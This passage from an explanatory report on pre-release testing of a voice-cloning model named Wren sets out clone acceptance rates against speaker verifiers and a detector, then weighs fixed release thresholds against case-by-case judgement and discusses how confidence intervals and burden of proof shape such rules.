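| Clones accepted by verifier B | 21% (18–24) | 20% (17–23) | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| Clones that pass both verifier A and the detector | 9% (7–11) | 2% (1–3) | 7 (5 to 9) |
| The same, after the detector trains on Wren's clones | 3% (2–4) | 2% (1–3) | 1 (0 to 2) |
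| Friends and relatives who believed the call | 60% (52–67) | 48% (40–56) | 12 (1 to 23) |
| Unauthorised requests that produced a clone | 0 of 300 (up to 1%) | No check | – |

The page should also give the verifiers' error rates on genuine speech and the share of people who believed a genuine recording (90%).

The intervals for the clones account for the correlation between the five clones of each target. With this correlation (ρ) at 0.5, each set of 2,000 clones gives as much information as 667 independent ones. Treating all 2,000 as independent would have made the intervals about 40% too narrow.

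Comparing Wren with the existing tool also helps explain the difference between groups. Verifier A's acceptance rate for Wren's clones is 10 points higher for adult learners than for native speakers. If this were only because the verifier is looser for adult learners, the existing tool should show a similar gap, but its gap is only 2 points. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from Wren, which may have trained on more accented speech. The evidence for this is only just strong enough, because the 8-point difference between the two gaps could be anything from about 1 to 15 points.

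### How two people could read the same page

The company's release manager would probably concentrate on the last column. A fraudster can already get 55% of clones past verifier A with free software, and Wren raises that by 7 points. Wren makes almost no difference against verifier B. Its clones get past the detector more often, but most of that advantage disappears once the detector has trained on them. Nobody got past the consent check. The manager might decide to give detector makers a few thousand clones, wait six weeks and release the model.

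A government official responsible for preventing fraud might argue from Wren's own results that it should stay unreleased until the company has a stronger consent check and has found out why adult learners are at greater risk. Verifier A would let a fraudster into the accounts of 85% of targets within five tries. Three in five friends and relatives believed the call, and a parent answering the phone will have no detector. The official might also doubt the consent check, since even a 1% failure rate would give a persistent attacker a good chance of getting a clone, and the company could relax the check next year, as others have.

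The manager and the official have both read the numbers correctly, but they are asking different questions. The manager is asking how much worse Wren would make things, while the official is asking how bad things would be with Wren in use. The manager's question is the right one for predicting this release's effect, but it ignores the cumulative effect of many such releases.

They also rely on evidence of different quality. The manager's case depends heavily on the consent check, and 300 attempts are too few to show that it would withstand a determined attacker. The official's case depends partly on the calls, where the increase over the existing tool could be as little as 1 point or as much as 23. More testing could bring the two cases closer. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many friends and relatives, or 1,200 calls with clones. Another 2,700 attempts to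 bypass the consent check, if all of them failed, would lower the upper limit on its bypass rate to 0.1%.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

Agreeing on a threshold in advance is one way to settle arguments about whether to release a model. For example, a company might promise to delay any model whose clones get past a named verifier 5 percentage points more often than clones from the best existing tool.

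The main argument for a fixed trigger is that people judge evidence differently once they know what they could lose by acting on it. By the time the results arrive, the company has paid for the training run and perhaps announced a launch date, and a table with nine rows will nearly always contain something reassuring. Setting the trigger in advance guards against this, as it does for a verifier's threshold. Outsiders can also check much more easily whether a company kept a numerical promise than whether it kept a promise to use good judgement.

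The main argument for judging case by case is that the same increase can matter much more for one release than for another. A 7-point increase matters more for a model that anyone can download than for one behind a strong consent check, and it matters less if every bank is about to replace the verifier. An absolute limit could also block a model that adds nothing to what fraudsters already have. In *RVCBench*, a verifier accepted more than 90% of the clones of audiobook readers from at least 11 of the 18 models, all of which are already public. A rule against releasing anything above 90% on that test would have blocked a new model that was no more useful to fraudsters, and the existing models would have stayed available.

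A fixed trigger also requires more choices than its single number suggests. Wren's increase on verifier A was 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. Whether that sets off a 5-point trigger depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

- If the rule uses the measured increase, the company must delay, because 7 is more than 5.
- If the company must show that the increase is below 5 points, it must delay, because the increase could be as high as 11.
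- If somebody else must show that the increase is above 5 points, the company can release the model, because the increase could be as low as 3.

The last version rewards small tests. A company that tested only 50 targets would have such a wide confidence interval that it could measure a 15-point increase and still release the model. FIDO puts the burden of proof on the vendor, at least for false accepts and false rejects, by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit. A similar rule for generators would give developers a reason to run bigger tests. It would also block some harmless models. A model exactly as good as the existing tool would pass about three times in four with 400 targets, and nine times in ten with about 600. That seems a reasonable amount of testing to expect from a company that wants to release a voice cloner to millions of people.

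The choice of verifier matters just as much, since Wren would pass all three versions of the rule if the company had named verifier B. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the verifiers, and the rule should apply to the worst result. The comparison should include a fixed old generator as well as the best current one, so that a series of small increases eventually triggers the rule.

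A trigger is much easier to justify if it leads to a delay and an outside review than if it leads to a ban. Nobody knows enough about how acceptance rates relate to fraud to say that 5 points is acceptable and 6 is not, so a permanent ban at 6 would be hard to defend. If the threshold turns out to be too strict, a delay of a few weeks harms the developer much less than a ban would. It also gives detector makers time to train on the new clones. The reviewers could consider everything the threshold doesn't cover, including the consent check, the difference between groups and the calls to relatives. If they recommend release, they should have to publish the table and their reasons, so that a bank or regulator who interprets the table differently can say so before the model is out.
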